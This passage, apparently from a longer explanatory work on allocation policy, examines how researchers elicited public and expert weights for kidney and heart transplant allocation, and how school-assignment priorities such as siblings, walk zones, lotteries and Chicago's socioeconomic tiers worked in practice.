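To find out which features could count, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then named four patient features that a new policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded features that the US exchange already used, such as medical compatibility.

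| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems, such as cancer | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

They kept only categories with more supporters than opponents, which ruled out race. They then took the top three, because mentions fell sharply after the third.

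These counts show what came to people's minds, which may differ from what they would accept if asked. Freedman and colleagues concede that 30 of the 100 might have said yes to criminal record if asked about it directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers cut the list by number of mentions, which removed expected length and quality of life, even though it had eight supporters for every opponent, the same ratio as age. Many people want age to count because it predicts how long a patient will live, so the researchers may have dropped the feature that age was standing in for.

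To find out how much the three features should count, the researchers then asked a new group of 289 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These options make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

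The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each comparison as a contest. If profile *i* has score *p*ᵢ and profile *j* has score *p*ⱼ, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Suppose 100 people compare three patients: 63 prefer A to B, 72 prefer A to C and 58 prefer B to C. If A's score is fixed at 1.00, the best fit gives B 0.57 and C 0.40. The model then predicts that A beats B with probability 1.00/(1.00 + 0.57), or 64%, that A beats C 71% of the time, and that B beats C 59% of the time. Each prediction is about one percentage point off because two adjustable scores can't match all three results exactly.

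The real survey gave these results:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
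| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The researchers also fitted a version with one weight per feature. In that version, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past cancer by 0.29. A patient with all three scores 0.09 × 0.13 × 0.29, or about 0.003. (The published table seems to list these scores against the wrong profiles, since the multiplication works only if they follow the order of the profile numbers.)

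The algorithm used the scores only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reached that number. In the simplest tie, one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two patients have type B and donors of type A. Only one of the two type-B patients can swap, so the algorithm chooses the one with the higher score. The researchers limited the scores to breaking ties because nobody had asked the participants whether, for example, two patients with low scores should come before one with a high score.

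In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whether or not it used the scores. Every profile had roughly that chance without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

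### Why the size of the weights made little difference

Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top profile through 0.999 and 0.998 down to 0.993. The matches hardly changed, so only the ranking of the profiles seemed to matter.

This makes sense for a tie-break, because when two patients compete for one place, the algorithm picks the same one under any weights that rank the profiles in the same order. The sizes of the weights matter only in more complicated ties, such as when the algorithm can match either the top and bottom profiles or the second and third. With the original scores, it chooses the top and bottom, by 1.003 to 0.339. With the nearly equal scores, it chooses the middle two, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare in the simulation or have balanced out in the totals.

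The result doesn't carry over to a points system, whose designer needs to know how much each feature should count. At the day centre, Ben overtook Ana with a bonus of 25 points but not with one of 10. Bradley-Terry scores are a poor guide to this because they measure how predictably people choose one profile over another. If everyone slightly preferred one patient, that patient's score would be enormously higher, although nobody thought the difference important. Freedman and colleagues warn that a score four times as high doesn't make saving a patient four times as important.

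The researchers also advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were recruited online, had no particular stake in transplants, and may not have known the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. A real exchange would need to distinguish more than two ages, and the researchers would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part.

### Weighing attributes that a committee had chosen

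OPTN asked a more expert group, but only about how much each attribute should count. Its kidney committee had already spent much of 2020 and 2021 choosing the attributes for continuous distribution, the planned single score, and checking them against the transplant act and the Final Rule. The community then rated their importance. Temple dates this exercise to the fall of 2021, but Larkin's (2022) results report, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, shows that it ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022.

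OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which asks people how strongly they prefer one thing to another. The committee first reduced its ten attributes to eight, partly by combining blood type and CPRA into "candidate biology". Participants compared the attributes in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and software turned the ratings into weights. If a participant thinks urgency is three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time is twice as important as a short journey, urgency should be six times as important as a short journey. Scaling 6, 2 and 1 to add up to 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Participants state the strength of their preferences directly, whereas the Bradley-Terry model estimates it from how often people choose each side.

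The 431 participants put medical urgency first and placement efficiency last. Hospital professionals made up 65% of them and patients 10%, and Larkin cautions that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". The report therefore also gives results with six groups weighted equally. But the general public and others, who formed one group, made up only about 1% of participants, so a handful of people carried a sixth of the weight in those results.

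The ratings also depend on what people picture. For waiting time, participants were asked to imagine someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, and they would presumably have given less weight to a three-year wait. Four days after the exercise began, OPTN reworded its description of a nearby candidate to make clear that the other patient was very far away and the kidney would need a long flight.

Some comments were about which features should count. One participant wanted to know whether the patient's own behaviour had contributed to the urgency, but no attribute covered that. Another objected to comparing children with adults who have long life expectancies, because a child would normally be expected to live longer. Rating attributes separately can't resolve this overlap between age and life expectancy, because the same advantage may earn points twice.

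Researchers can ask experts first whether a feature should count, and then how much. *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria* reports a study that started with ten possible criteria from the literature and one that the researchers proposed. They kept the eight that experts confirmed, then asked for weights. This order separates criteria that experts would exclude from those they would give little weight, although the result is only as representative as the panel.

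Designers can also work out weights from an existing policy without asking anyone. When they did this for the old US lung rules, they found that closeness to the donor carried 81% of the weight, according to slides from Optum Health Education (2022). That figure reflects what the old rules did, and it's hard to believe that anyone would have chosen it deliberately. The exercise that followed gave a very different result.

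### Asking about results instead of patients

The community's ratings supplied only the first set of kidney weights. The MIT researchers then searched for weights that came close to the results the committee wanted, such as equal access for patients with different CPRAs and no loss of access for patients with blood types O and B.

Faster simulations made the search practical. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They present results from 50,000 simulated policies, which would have taken about 34 years to run one after another at the old speed. They highlight four policies that balance the objectives differently, and committee members could explore the results on an interactive website.

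This approach helps because few people can predict what a weight of 0.05 on waiting time will do. But the committee still had to set the objectives, and several of them simply preserve existing priorities. For past donors, the aim was to "maintain high priority". A committee can use an optimiser to find the weights that keep past donors near the top of the list, but not to decide whether they should be there.

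In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) criticise both Freedman's method and OPTN's for asking people about the means of allocation when the ends are what matter. Their participants instead compared the results of two whole systems for allocating hearts. In one question, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and more years of life per donor, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from poor areas.

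Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. On average they gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and 0.12 to the overall transplant rate. They gave 0.10 to the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 to the rate for patients from poor areas and 0.04 to travel distance. Each person's fitted weights predicted 76% of that person's answers to ten further questions. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better.

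The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average of these weights and tested it on data from 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current US rules. However, a simple rule that always chose the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving priority to years of life, and the exact balance among the other five results added little to the total score. That balance mattered more to patients from poor areas, whose transplant rate was 66% under the trained policy and 61% under the simple rule.

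People who are asked only about results may not get to say which features an algorithm may use. An optimiser could raise the transplant rate for poor areas by using each patient's neighbourhood, and someone who wants the higher rate may still object to that. Zilberstein and colleagues treat features as part of the means, which they would leave to the optimiser. But much of the argument over age and race was about whether a hospital or OPTN may use the feature at all, even for a good result.

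Choices between individual patients can also miss values that concern a rule as a whole, as Flanigan and Si (2026) show mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone who wants harm spread in proportion across groups can't say who should lose in one case without knowing what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that some of these values can't be detected from the answers, even if the researcher suspects they exist. A participant in Freedman's survey could have favoured the 30-year-old every time and still wanted older patients to keep a reasonable share of kidneys, but the survey had no way to record this. Older patients' share was the main worry in the public comments on the 2011 age plan.

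### Asking the people affected

None of these surveys drew mainly on the people who stood to gain or lose. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues consulted such people in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with a service that carries donated food to charities. Food donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and the service's staff each helped build a model of how they would trade fairness against efficiency when deciding where to send a donation. The researchers then used the models to cast votes on each delivery.

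Voting shows disagreements that a single set of scores hides. Suppose 60% of choices favour the patient with children. Everyone might lean slightly that way, or 60% of people might be certain and the other 40% firmly opposed. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would give the same scores in both cases. Freedman addressed this problem in a later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which presents an algorithm for people whose moral views conflict. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than models of groups.

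A vote doesn't settle which features may count. If most of the models give weight to a feature, the minority that considers it inadmissible loses, just as it would if it only preferred a smaller weight. The people affected may also object to the whole project, as Amsterdam's council of benefit claimants did to a fraud score, but respondents who have to choose between patient A and patient B can't express that objection.

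### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the patients and features. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included.

When almost everyone agreed on a case, individuals also repeated their own answer more than 99% of the time. In three disputed cases, they went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these cases, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work. The first patient got 52.9% of the choices, a majority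 that could easily disappear if people were asked again on another day.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste, because they took longer over the ones that departed from their usual choice. They changed most when their other answers implied that they rated the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for measuring the weight people give each feature, because close choices reveal the most about how they trade one feature against another.

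Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, more than half of the apparent inconsistency may come from the fitting, because models fitted to an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time.

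A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions, and they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have decided that the other features were irrelevant, or they might have been tired. A designer should respect a change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

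One remedy is to let people say they can't decide. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. But people may not use the option much. Participants in the heart study could answer "too close to call", and did so for only 12 of the 260 test questions, though the pairs were random and many were probably easy.

### What people mean when they say a feature counts

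Interviews can reveal reasons that people's choices don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Almost all of them said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Almost all brought up age as relevant, although several worried about discrimination, and two would have counted it only against patients much older than the others. They disagreed about dependents, criminal records and past habits.

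People who agreed that a feature should count often had different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for ignoring warnings. These reasons can produce the same choice in a survey but lead to different rules. Someone worried about the new kidney might accept a patient who has completed addiction treatment, while someone who wants to hold the patient responsible might not. Freedman's participants penalized heavy drinking more than past cancer, but their choices don't show which of these reasons they had.

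Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. Others gave weight to waiting time only after about five years, when they thought dialysis became more dangerous. Three suggested that features they considered partly unfair should get little or no weight, or should be used only to break ties. A survey that collects only weights would miss these views about how to use a feature.

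Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their views. So the list of features people consider relevant can be unstable, as well as the weights they give them, though some of these changes look like improvements because people made them after thinking of new reasons. Two reconsidered whether dependents should count when the interviewer asked why they mattered. Another had ruled out the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but in a hard case found the difference in hours difficult to ignore, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This person had begun to treat working hours as a proxy for quality of life. A designer would have left out working hours if they had asked this person only for a list of features, but included them if they had looked only at the person's choices.

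## Siblings, distance and lotteries in school assignment

School districts have mostly chosen their features without surveys, drawing a short list from education law and local politics. Children with a sibling at the school usually go first, then children who live nearby, and a lottery breaks ties. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, showed how a procedure could combine such priorities with families' preferences. They stress that the priorities come from state and local law rather than from the schools' own preferences, since a public school shouldn't reject a child for her personality or ability.

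### How deferred acceptance works

One of the two procedures they proposed was deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published in 1962 as a way to match students with colleges. Every pupil applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils then apply to their next choice, where they may displace pupils with lower priority. When a round ends with no rejections, the provisional places become final.

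In an invented example, four pupils need places at three schools. Ash and Birch have one seat each, and Cedar has two. Siblings come first, then pupils who live nearby, then everyone else. Within each group, pupils are ranked by lottery number, starting with 1.

| Pupil | Choices in order | Claim to priority | Lottery number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Lives near Birch | 4 |
| Iris | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Lives near Ash | 2 |
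| Jamal | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Has a sister at Ash | 3 |
| Kira | Ash, Cedar, Birch | Lives near Cedar | 1 |

1. Hugo, Iris and Kira apply to Ash, which keeps Iris because she lives nearby. Birch keeps Jamal, its only applicant.
2. Hugo tries Birch and displaces Jamal, because Hugo lives nearby. Kira gets a seat at Cedar.
3. Jamal tries Ash, where having a sister puts him ahead of Iris.
4. Iris tries Birch, but Hugo has priority there.
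5. Iris takes the second seat at Cedar, and the procedure ends.

Keeping places provisional protects families who list their true choices. Boston used to make each round's places final. Under that method Iris would have kept Ash and Jamal would have kept Birch, so Hugo would have found Birch full in the second round and ended up at Cedar. He could have secured Birch by falsely ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, no pupil can gain by misstating their preferences. Boston adopted it after a review that began in 2003.

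The procedure has no view about who ought to come first. Here are the results for the same four lists under different priorities:

| Order of priority | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling, nearby, lottery | Jamal | Hugo | Iris, Kira |
| Nearby, sibling, lottery | Iris | Hugo | Jamal, Kira |
| Sibling, lottery | Jamal | Iris | Hugo, Kira |
| Lottery only | Kira | Iris | Hugo, Jamal |

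Every pupil except Hugo gets a place at Ash under at least one of the rules. No row is mathematically better than the others, so the moral choice is which priorities and tie-break to use.

The choice of procedure does affect how a priority can be used, though. Deferred acceptance guarantees that nobody misses a seat they wanted while a pupil with lower priority at that school gets one. In the first row, this guarantee prevents a swap that would benefit both Hugo, who is at Birch and prefers Ash, and Jamal, who is at Ash and prefers Birch. The swap would give Hugo a seat at Ash that Iris wanted and had higher priority for. The other procedure that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed, top trading cycles, allows the swap. It lets pupils trade their priorities, so in effect Hugo gets into Ash because of Jamal's sister. A district that gives priority to siblings only to keep families together might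 not want that.

### Who should come first

The case for sibling priority is practical, because a parent can't take children to two different schools at the same time. The San Francisco Unified School District's *Tiebreakers* states that the district's rule is meant to keep a family's children together. Children count as siblings if they live at the same address and have the same parent or guardian, so a boy whose half-sister lives with her other parent gets no priority at her school. The older child must also still be attending the school the following year. Twins starting school together can't get priority from each other, but their parents can link the two applications. The district then admits both twins to a school or neither, so both may get a school lower on their list than one of them would have got alone.

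This convenience reduces other families' chances of getting a place. Suppose 25 younger siblings and 140 other children apply to a school with 60 seats. With sibling priority, the 140 compete for 35 seats and each has a 25% chance, compared with 36% without it. The school admits 60 children either way, so the priority concentrates its places in fewer families. It also preserves old advantages, since a family that got its first child in by living nearby can move away and still have priority for the second. Boston's order of priority from 1999 limited this by ranking siblings who lived within walking distance above siblings who didn't.

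Children who live near a school have a claim to priority there because a short journey saves time and money, and because children who go to school with their neighbours have friends close to home. For some families, a nearby school is close to a need. One mother in San Francisco told researchers that she couldn't get a kindergartner with special needs up three blocks of hill in the rain without a car.

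The usual complaint about distance priority is that it carries differences in house prices into school admissions. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez note that wealthy parents had school choice before any district offered it, because they could afford to move to areas with good schools. Giving priority to people who live nearby makes homes near those schools more attractive, and families who can't afford one rank lower. Distance is therefore partly a proxy for wealth, even though the algorithm doesn't use income. Distance alone also doesn't distinguish a mother without a car from a couple who paid extra to live near the school.

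With a lottery, nobody can buy a better place in the order, but designers must still choose between drawing one number per pupil and drawing a new one for each school. Separate draws can seem kinder because a child with a bad number at one school may get a good one at the next, but they can also leave two pupils at each other's preferred schools purely through luck. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez suggest that a single draw is better for deferred acceptance because it avoids this extra inefficiency.

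Families find lottery numbers hard to interpret. NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* gives the example of a child who is 75th of 100 applicants to a programme. If 30 of the applicants with better numbers get places at programmes they prefer, the child is effectively 45th, but the family can't know this in advance. Some parents also object that a lottery ignores merit, a complaint that became a national dispute in Chile.

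Sibling and distance priorities sort applicants into a few large groups, as the coarse need scores do at the day centre. At a crowded school, the lottery may therefore decide who gets most of the contested places, even though officials call it a tie-break.

### Boston's walk zones

Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to assign pupils in 1999, and many residents then wanted to return to neighbourhood schools. The school committee kept school choice but tried to make distance count for half of each school's seats, by giving priority for those seats to pupils in the "walk zone", the area within walking distance. The superintendent hoped this would satisfy both sides.

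Local pupils had priority for half the seats and could also compete for the rest, so they should have ended up with more than half. At popular schools, however, their share stayed at about 50%. In January 2012 the mayor, Thomas Menino, called for children to attend schools closer to home, which started a year of argument, with more than 70 public meetings. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the reason local pupils' share was no higher emerged when simulations compared the existing system with two alternatives, one with walk-zone priority at every seat and one with none. The existing system gave almost the same results as having none.

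In *Reserve Design*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) explain why using the example of a school with 100 seats and 200 applicants, half of them from the walk zone. For simplicity, we can give the walk-zone pupils the odd lottery numbers from 1 to 199 and the others the even numbers from 2 to 200.

Boston's software filled the walk-zone seats first. If a school has 50 walk-zone seats and 50 open seats, and walk-zone pupils hold the odd lottery numbers while outsiders hold the even ones, the walk-zone seats go to the walk-zone pupils with the best numbers, 1 to 99. The remaining walk-zone pupils all have numbers above 100, so the open seats go to outsiders with numbers 2 to 100. The school admits the same 100 pupils as it would have with no priority, because the walk-zone seats went to local pupils who would have got in anyway.

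If the open seats are filled first instead, pupils 1 to 50 take them, 25 from each group. The walk-zone seats then go to the next 50 local pupils, whose numbers range from 51 to 149.

| Rule | Walk-zone pupils admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 50 | 50 |
| Priority at 50 seats, filled first (Boston) | 50 | 50 |
| Priority at 50 seats, filled last | 75 | 25 |
| Priority at all 100 seats | 100 | 0 |

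A new lottery for the open seats would solve only part of the problem. The 50 remaining walk-zone pupils would no longer have worse lottery numbers than the other applicants, but they would still compete with 100 outsiders. On average they would win about 17 of the 50 open seats, bringing the walk-zone total to 67 instead of 75.

Dur and colleagues measured the effect in the real system by rerunning Boston's assignments for 2009 to 2012 with the families' actual lists and lottery numbers. They could reuse the lists because, under deferred acceptance, families have no reason to change their lists when the priorities change. The table shows the share of applicants who got a school in their own walk zone. K1 is a pre-kindergarten year and K2 is kindergarten.

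| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Priority at half the seats, open seats filled first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Priority at every seat | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

Removing the walk-zone priority would have changed the result for only 3% of the 8,333 K1 applicants. Applying it to every seat would have changed the result for 19%, so the small effect wasn't because most families wanted local schools anyway. Dur and colleagues calculated that Boston's system was equivalent to filling the open seats first and reserving only 5% to 10% of seats for the walk zone. They call it closer to a 10–90 compromise than the 50–50 one the city had announced.

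Reversing the order wouldn't have produced the halfway result people had in mind, either. In K1, priority at every seat would have placed 938 more children in walk-zone schools than no priority, so halfway would be about 470 more. Boston's system placed 81 more, and the reverse order would have placed 721 more. A committee that wants a particular result has to set the number of reserved seats and the order together, then check the outcome.

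Either order can be a reasonable policy, but Boston promised one and used the other, apparently without anyone noticing. *Minimalist Market Design* calls the order Boston used a "minimum guarantee" and the reverse "over-and-above". A minimum guarantee helps local pupils only at schools where they would otherwise get fewer than half the places. Many Indian engineering colleges, which reserve seats for disadvantaged castes, use the over-and-above order. An applicant from one of these castes who would qualify without help takes an ordinary seat, which leaves the reserved seat for someone who needs it.

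Distance was thus an admissible feature in Boston's official policy for years but had almost no effect, even though both sides were arguing over it. Neither the list of priorities nor the percentage of seats reserved would have shown this. The surest check is to run the system again without the feature and count the people whose results change, as Dur and colleagues did.

### What replaced the priority

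The finding became public during the debate, when *Priorities vs. Precedence*, a January 2013 discussion paper (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013), reported that the priority's intended effect was "almost fully lost". Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset. Supporters of choice wanted either to keep the existing order or to abolish the priority openly. In March 2013 the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing the priority. She argued that it hadn't worked as intended and that a new plan already favoured schools near home by limiting where families could apply.

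That plan, with later changes, is still in place. Under Boston Public Schools' *Student Assignment Policy*, each family with a child in kindergarten to grade 8 gets a list of schools based on its address. The list includes every school within a mile and, where needed, high-quality schools a little farther away. High schools remain open to the whole city. According to Boston Public Schools' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software then assigns places using the family's ranking, any priorities, a random number and the seats available. Having a sibling at a school still improves a child's chances, but applying early within a registration round does not.

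Distance therefore changed from a priority to an eligibility rule, which is a much stronger role. Under the old rule, a child outside the walk zone could still compete for a popular school's open seats, but under the new one, a child whose list leaves the school out can't apply at all. The effect depends on which schools are near home, and slides from the City of Boston (2020) show large differences. Charlestown and the central neighbourhoods had the most access to good schools within 1.5 miles, while no sixth-grader in Mattapan had a top-tier school that close. The extra schools on the list are meant to make up for such gaps, but they don't shorten the journey. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS's 'Showcase' features choices on schools* reports that studies found the plan hadn't always brought the "quality schools closer to home" that the district promised.

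### What parents made of San Francisco's rules

Boston's officials misunderstood their own school assignment system, so parents are unlikely to understand theirs. San Francisco has used a version of top trading cycles since 2011. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents who had used the San Francisco system, read 12 Reddit threads about it and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

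None of the 13 felt that they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents call it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although random numbers only separate children with the same priority. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." These parents were partly right, because the random number does decide for a child with no priority at a crowded school. But they wrongly concluded that nothing they did mattered, when their ranking of schools mattered a great deal.

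Others believed the opposite and looked for ways to beat the system. One parent had heard both that she should list as many schools as possible and that she should list only two. The second tip is harmful, because a short list can't improve a child's chance at the schools on it and leaves no other choices if those schools are full. The district's advice can also mislead. On its tiebreaker page, the district recommends listing a sibling's school first and warns that the child may otherwise go elsewhere. This is true, but only because the child may get a school the family ranked higher. A parent could think the sibling priority is lost unless the school comes first, as it was under Boston's old method.

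Robertson and colleagues suspect that privileged families used more strategy, partly because white applicants listed 16.5 schools on average, more than other groups. This is weak evidence, because the rules reward long lists, and a long list may only show that a family had time to visit schools. One parent compared the tours to a full-time job. The interviews are also limited because the researchers found the parents through online parenting groups, and all 12 who gave details had a degree-holder at home. But if these parents couldn't follow the rules, families with less time and less English probably did no better.

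Disappointed parents also told each other how to get around the result. They recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year. Both tactics favour parents with free time, a trait no district would list as a priority. San Francisco has since dropped the second round of applications and now automatically puts families on waiting lists for up to five of their top choices, which should reduce the advantage of persistence.

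For an ordinary elementary school, the tiebreakers now run in this order: siblings, children who live in the school's attendance area and already attend a public preschool class there, children from areas with low test scores, other children in the attendance area, and finally a random number. A higher tiebreaker beats any number of lower ones. Living nearby is only the fourth tiebreaker, and some schools don't have room for every child in their area. Robertson and colleagues found parents near popular schools who were angry that they couldn't count on a place. These parents seem to be a minority, since 94% of kindergarten applicants who list their attendance-area school get into it, according to SFUSD's *Student assignment policy*, updated in September 2026.

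On 13 October 2026 the school board nonetheless voted 5–2 to develop a system based on neighbourhoods, starting with elementary pupils in autumn 2028. "Families should not have to roll the dice," the superintendent, Maria Su, told the board, according to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026). Each child would have a guaranteed place near home. Families could still apply to some specialised schools. *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery* (Boehm, 2026) lists these as schools with language immersion, special education or classes from kindergarten to grade 8.

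The board passed over a more popular plan that offered the same neighbourhood place but let families apply to any school with room. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said that plan would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the one the board chose. Some parents feared that less choice would hurt lower-income families and the southeastern neighbourhoods. Board members answered that choice already favours families with the time to work the system, and that it lets some children leave struggling schools but does not improve those schools.

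Judging by the district's own figure, the guarantee would help few families directly, because nearly everyone who wants the local kindergarten already gets it. The change is larger for families who want to go elsewhere, and in 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants didn't list their attendance-area school. Staff still have to draw the boundaries and choose new tiebreakers, and the board expects to consider the details in April 2027. Since some schools can't hold all the children in their present areas, the district will have to move boundaries or add seats to honor the guarantee. Which side of a boundary a family lives on will matter more than it has since 2011.

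## Race, neighbourhood and merit in school admission

Seattle once ranked applicants to its crowded high schools by three main tiebreakers: having a sibling there, then race, then distance. The Supreme Court struck down the racial tiebreaker, and US districts have been looking for a lawful substitute since. In Chile the debate has been about merit. Parliament removed it from most school admissions in 2015 and is now considering restoring it.

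### What the Supreme Court barred in 2007

Seattle classed every pupil as white or nonwhite. When a school had more applicants than places and its racial balance differed too much from the district's, a tiebreaker favoured applicants who would bring it closer. Jefferson County in Kentucky, which includes Louisville, tried to keep the Black share of most schools between 15% and 50% and could refuse a transfer to stay within that range. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that both plans were unconstitutional.

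The majority thought Seattle's categories too crude. A school that was half white and half Asian counted as balanced, while one with sizeable white, Black, Latino and Asian groups did not if only 20% of its pupils were white. Seattle could also identify only 52 pupils whom the tiebreaker had sent to a school that they hadn't listed and wouldn't otherwise have attended. The majority reasoned that a racial classification with so little effect can hardly be necessary, although a district might expect a tie-break to be the easiest use of race to defend because it changes so few results.

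SCOTUSblog's *Justice Kennedy and a Warning Against Overreading the School Cases* explains that Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion controls because he supplied the fifth vote but rejected the other four justices' broader position. He accepted that districts have a compelling interest in avoiding racial isolation. He wrote that they could pursue it without sorting individual children by race, by choosing where to build schools, drawing attendance zones with a general awareness of who lives in them, recruiting in particular places and keeping statistics by race. If these methods failed, a district might consider race as one part of an individual assessment. That last option is probably no longer available, because in 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

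### Chicago's four tiers

Chicago had used racial targets at its selective high schools under a desegregation agreement that a court ended in 2009. It then replaced race with data about neighbourhoods. NBER's *Chicago's Experiment in Achieving Diversity in Elite Public Schools* notes that others held the plan up as a national model. In the version that ran for most of the following decade, it worked like this:

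1. Officials scored each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, on family income, adults' education, single parenthood, home ownership, languages spoken at home and the results of local schools.
2. They ranked the tracts and divided them into four tiers with roughly equal numbers of school-age children. Tier 1 was the most disadvantaged.
3. Each applicant received up to 900 points for grades and test results.
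4. The highest scorers in the whole city took 30% of a school's places.
5. The remaining 70% was divided equally among the tiers, and the highest scorers still without a place took them.

At a school with 200 places, 60 would be open to everyone and 35 would be reserved for each of the four tiers. Suppose pupils from Tier 4 won 45 of the open places and pupils from Tier 1 won 3. Tier 4 would end up with 80 places and Tier 1 with 38. Because the school filled its open places first, Tier 1's high scorers didn't use up the places reserved for their tier, a problem that had weakened Boston's walk-zone priority.

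Tiers are assigned by address, so a lawyer's daughter in a Tier 1 tract gets the same help as her poorest neighbour, while a poor child in a Tier 4 tract gets none. Tiers are also an imprecise substitute for race, because some Tier 1 places go to white pupils, and Black pupils in better-off areas compete in the tier where admission is hardest.

Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, measured how much this imprecision lowered entrance scores by comparing the tiers with a plan that reached the same racial diversity by considering race directly. For example, if a school's average entrance score fell by 20 points under the tiers, and a race-based plan could have produced the same diversity with a fall of 5, the tiers would be 5/20, or 25%, efficient. In the 2016 version of the study, Ellison and Pathak put the actual figures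 at 24% and 20% for the two most competitive schools, so about three-quarters of the fall in scores was avoidable.

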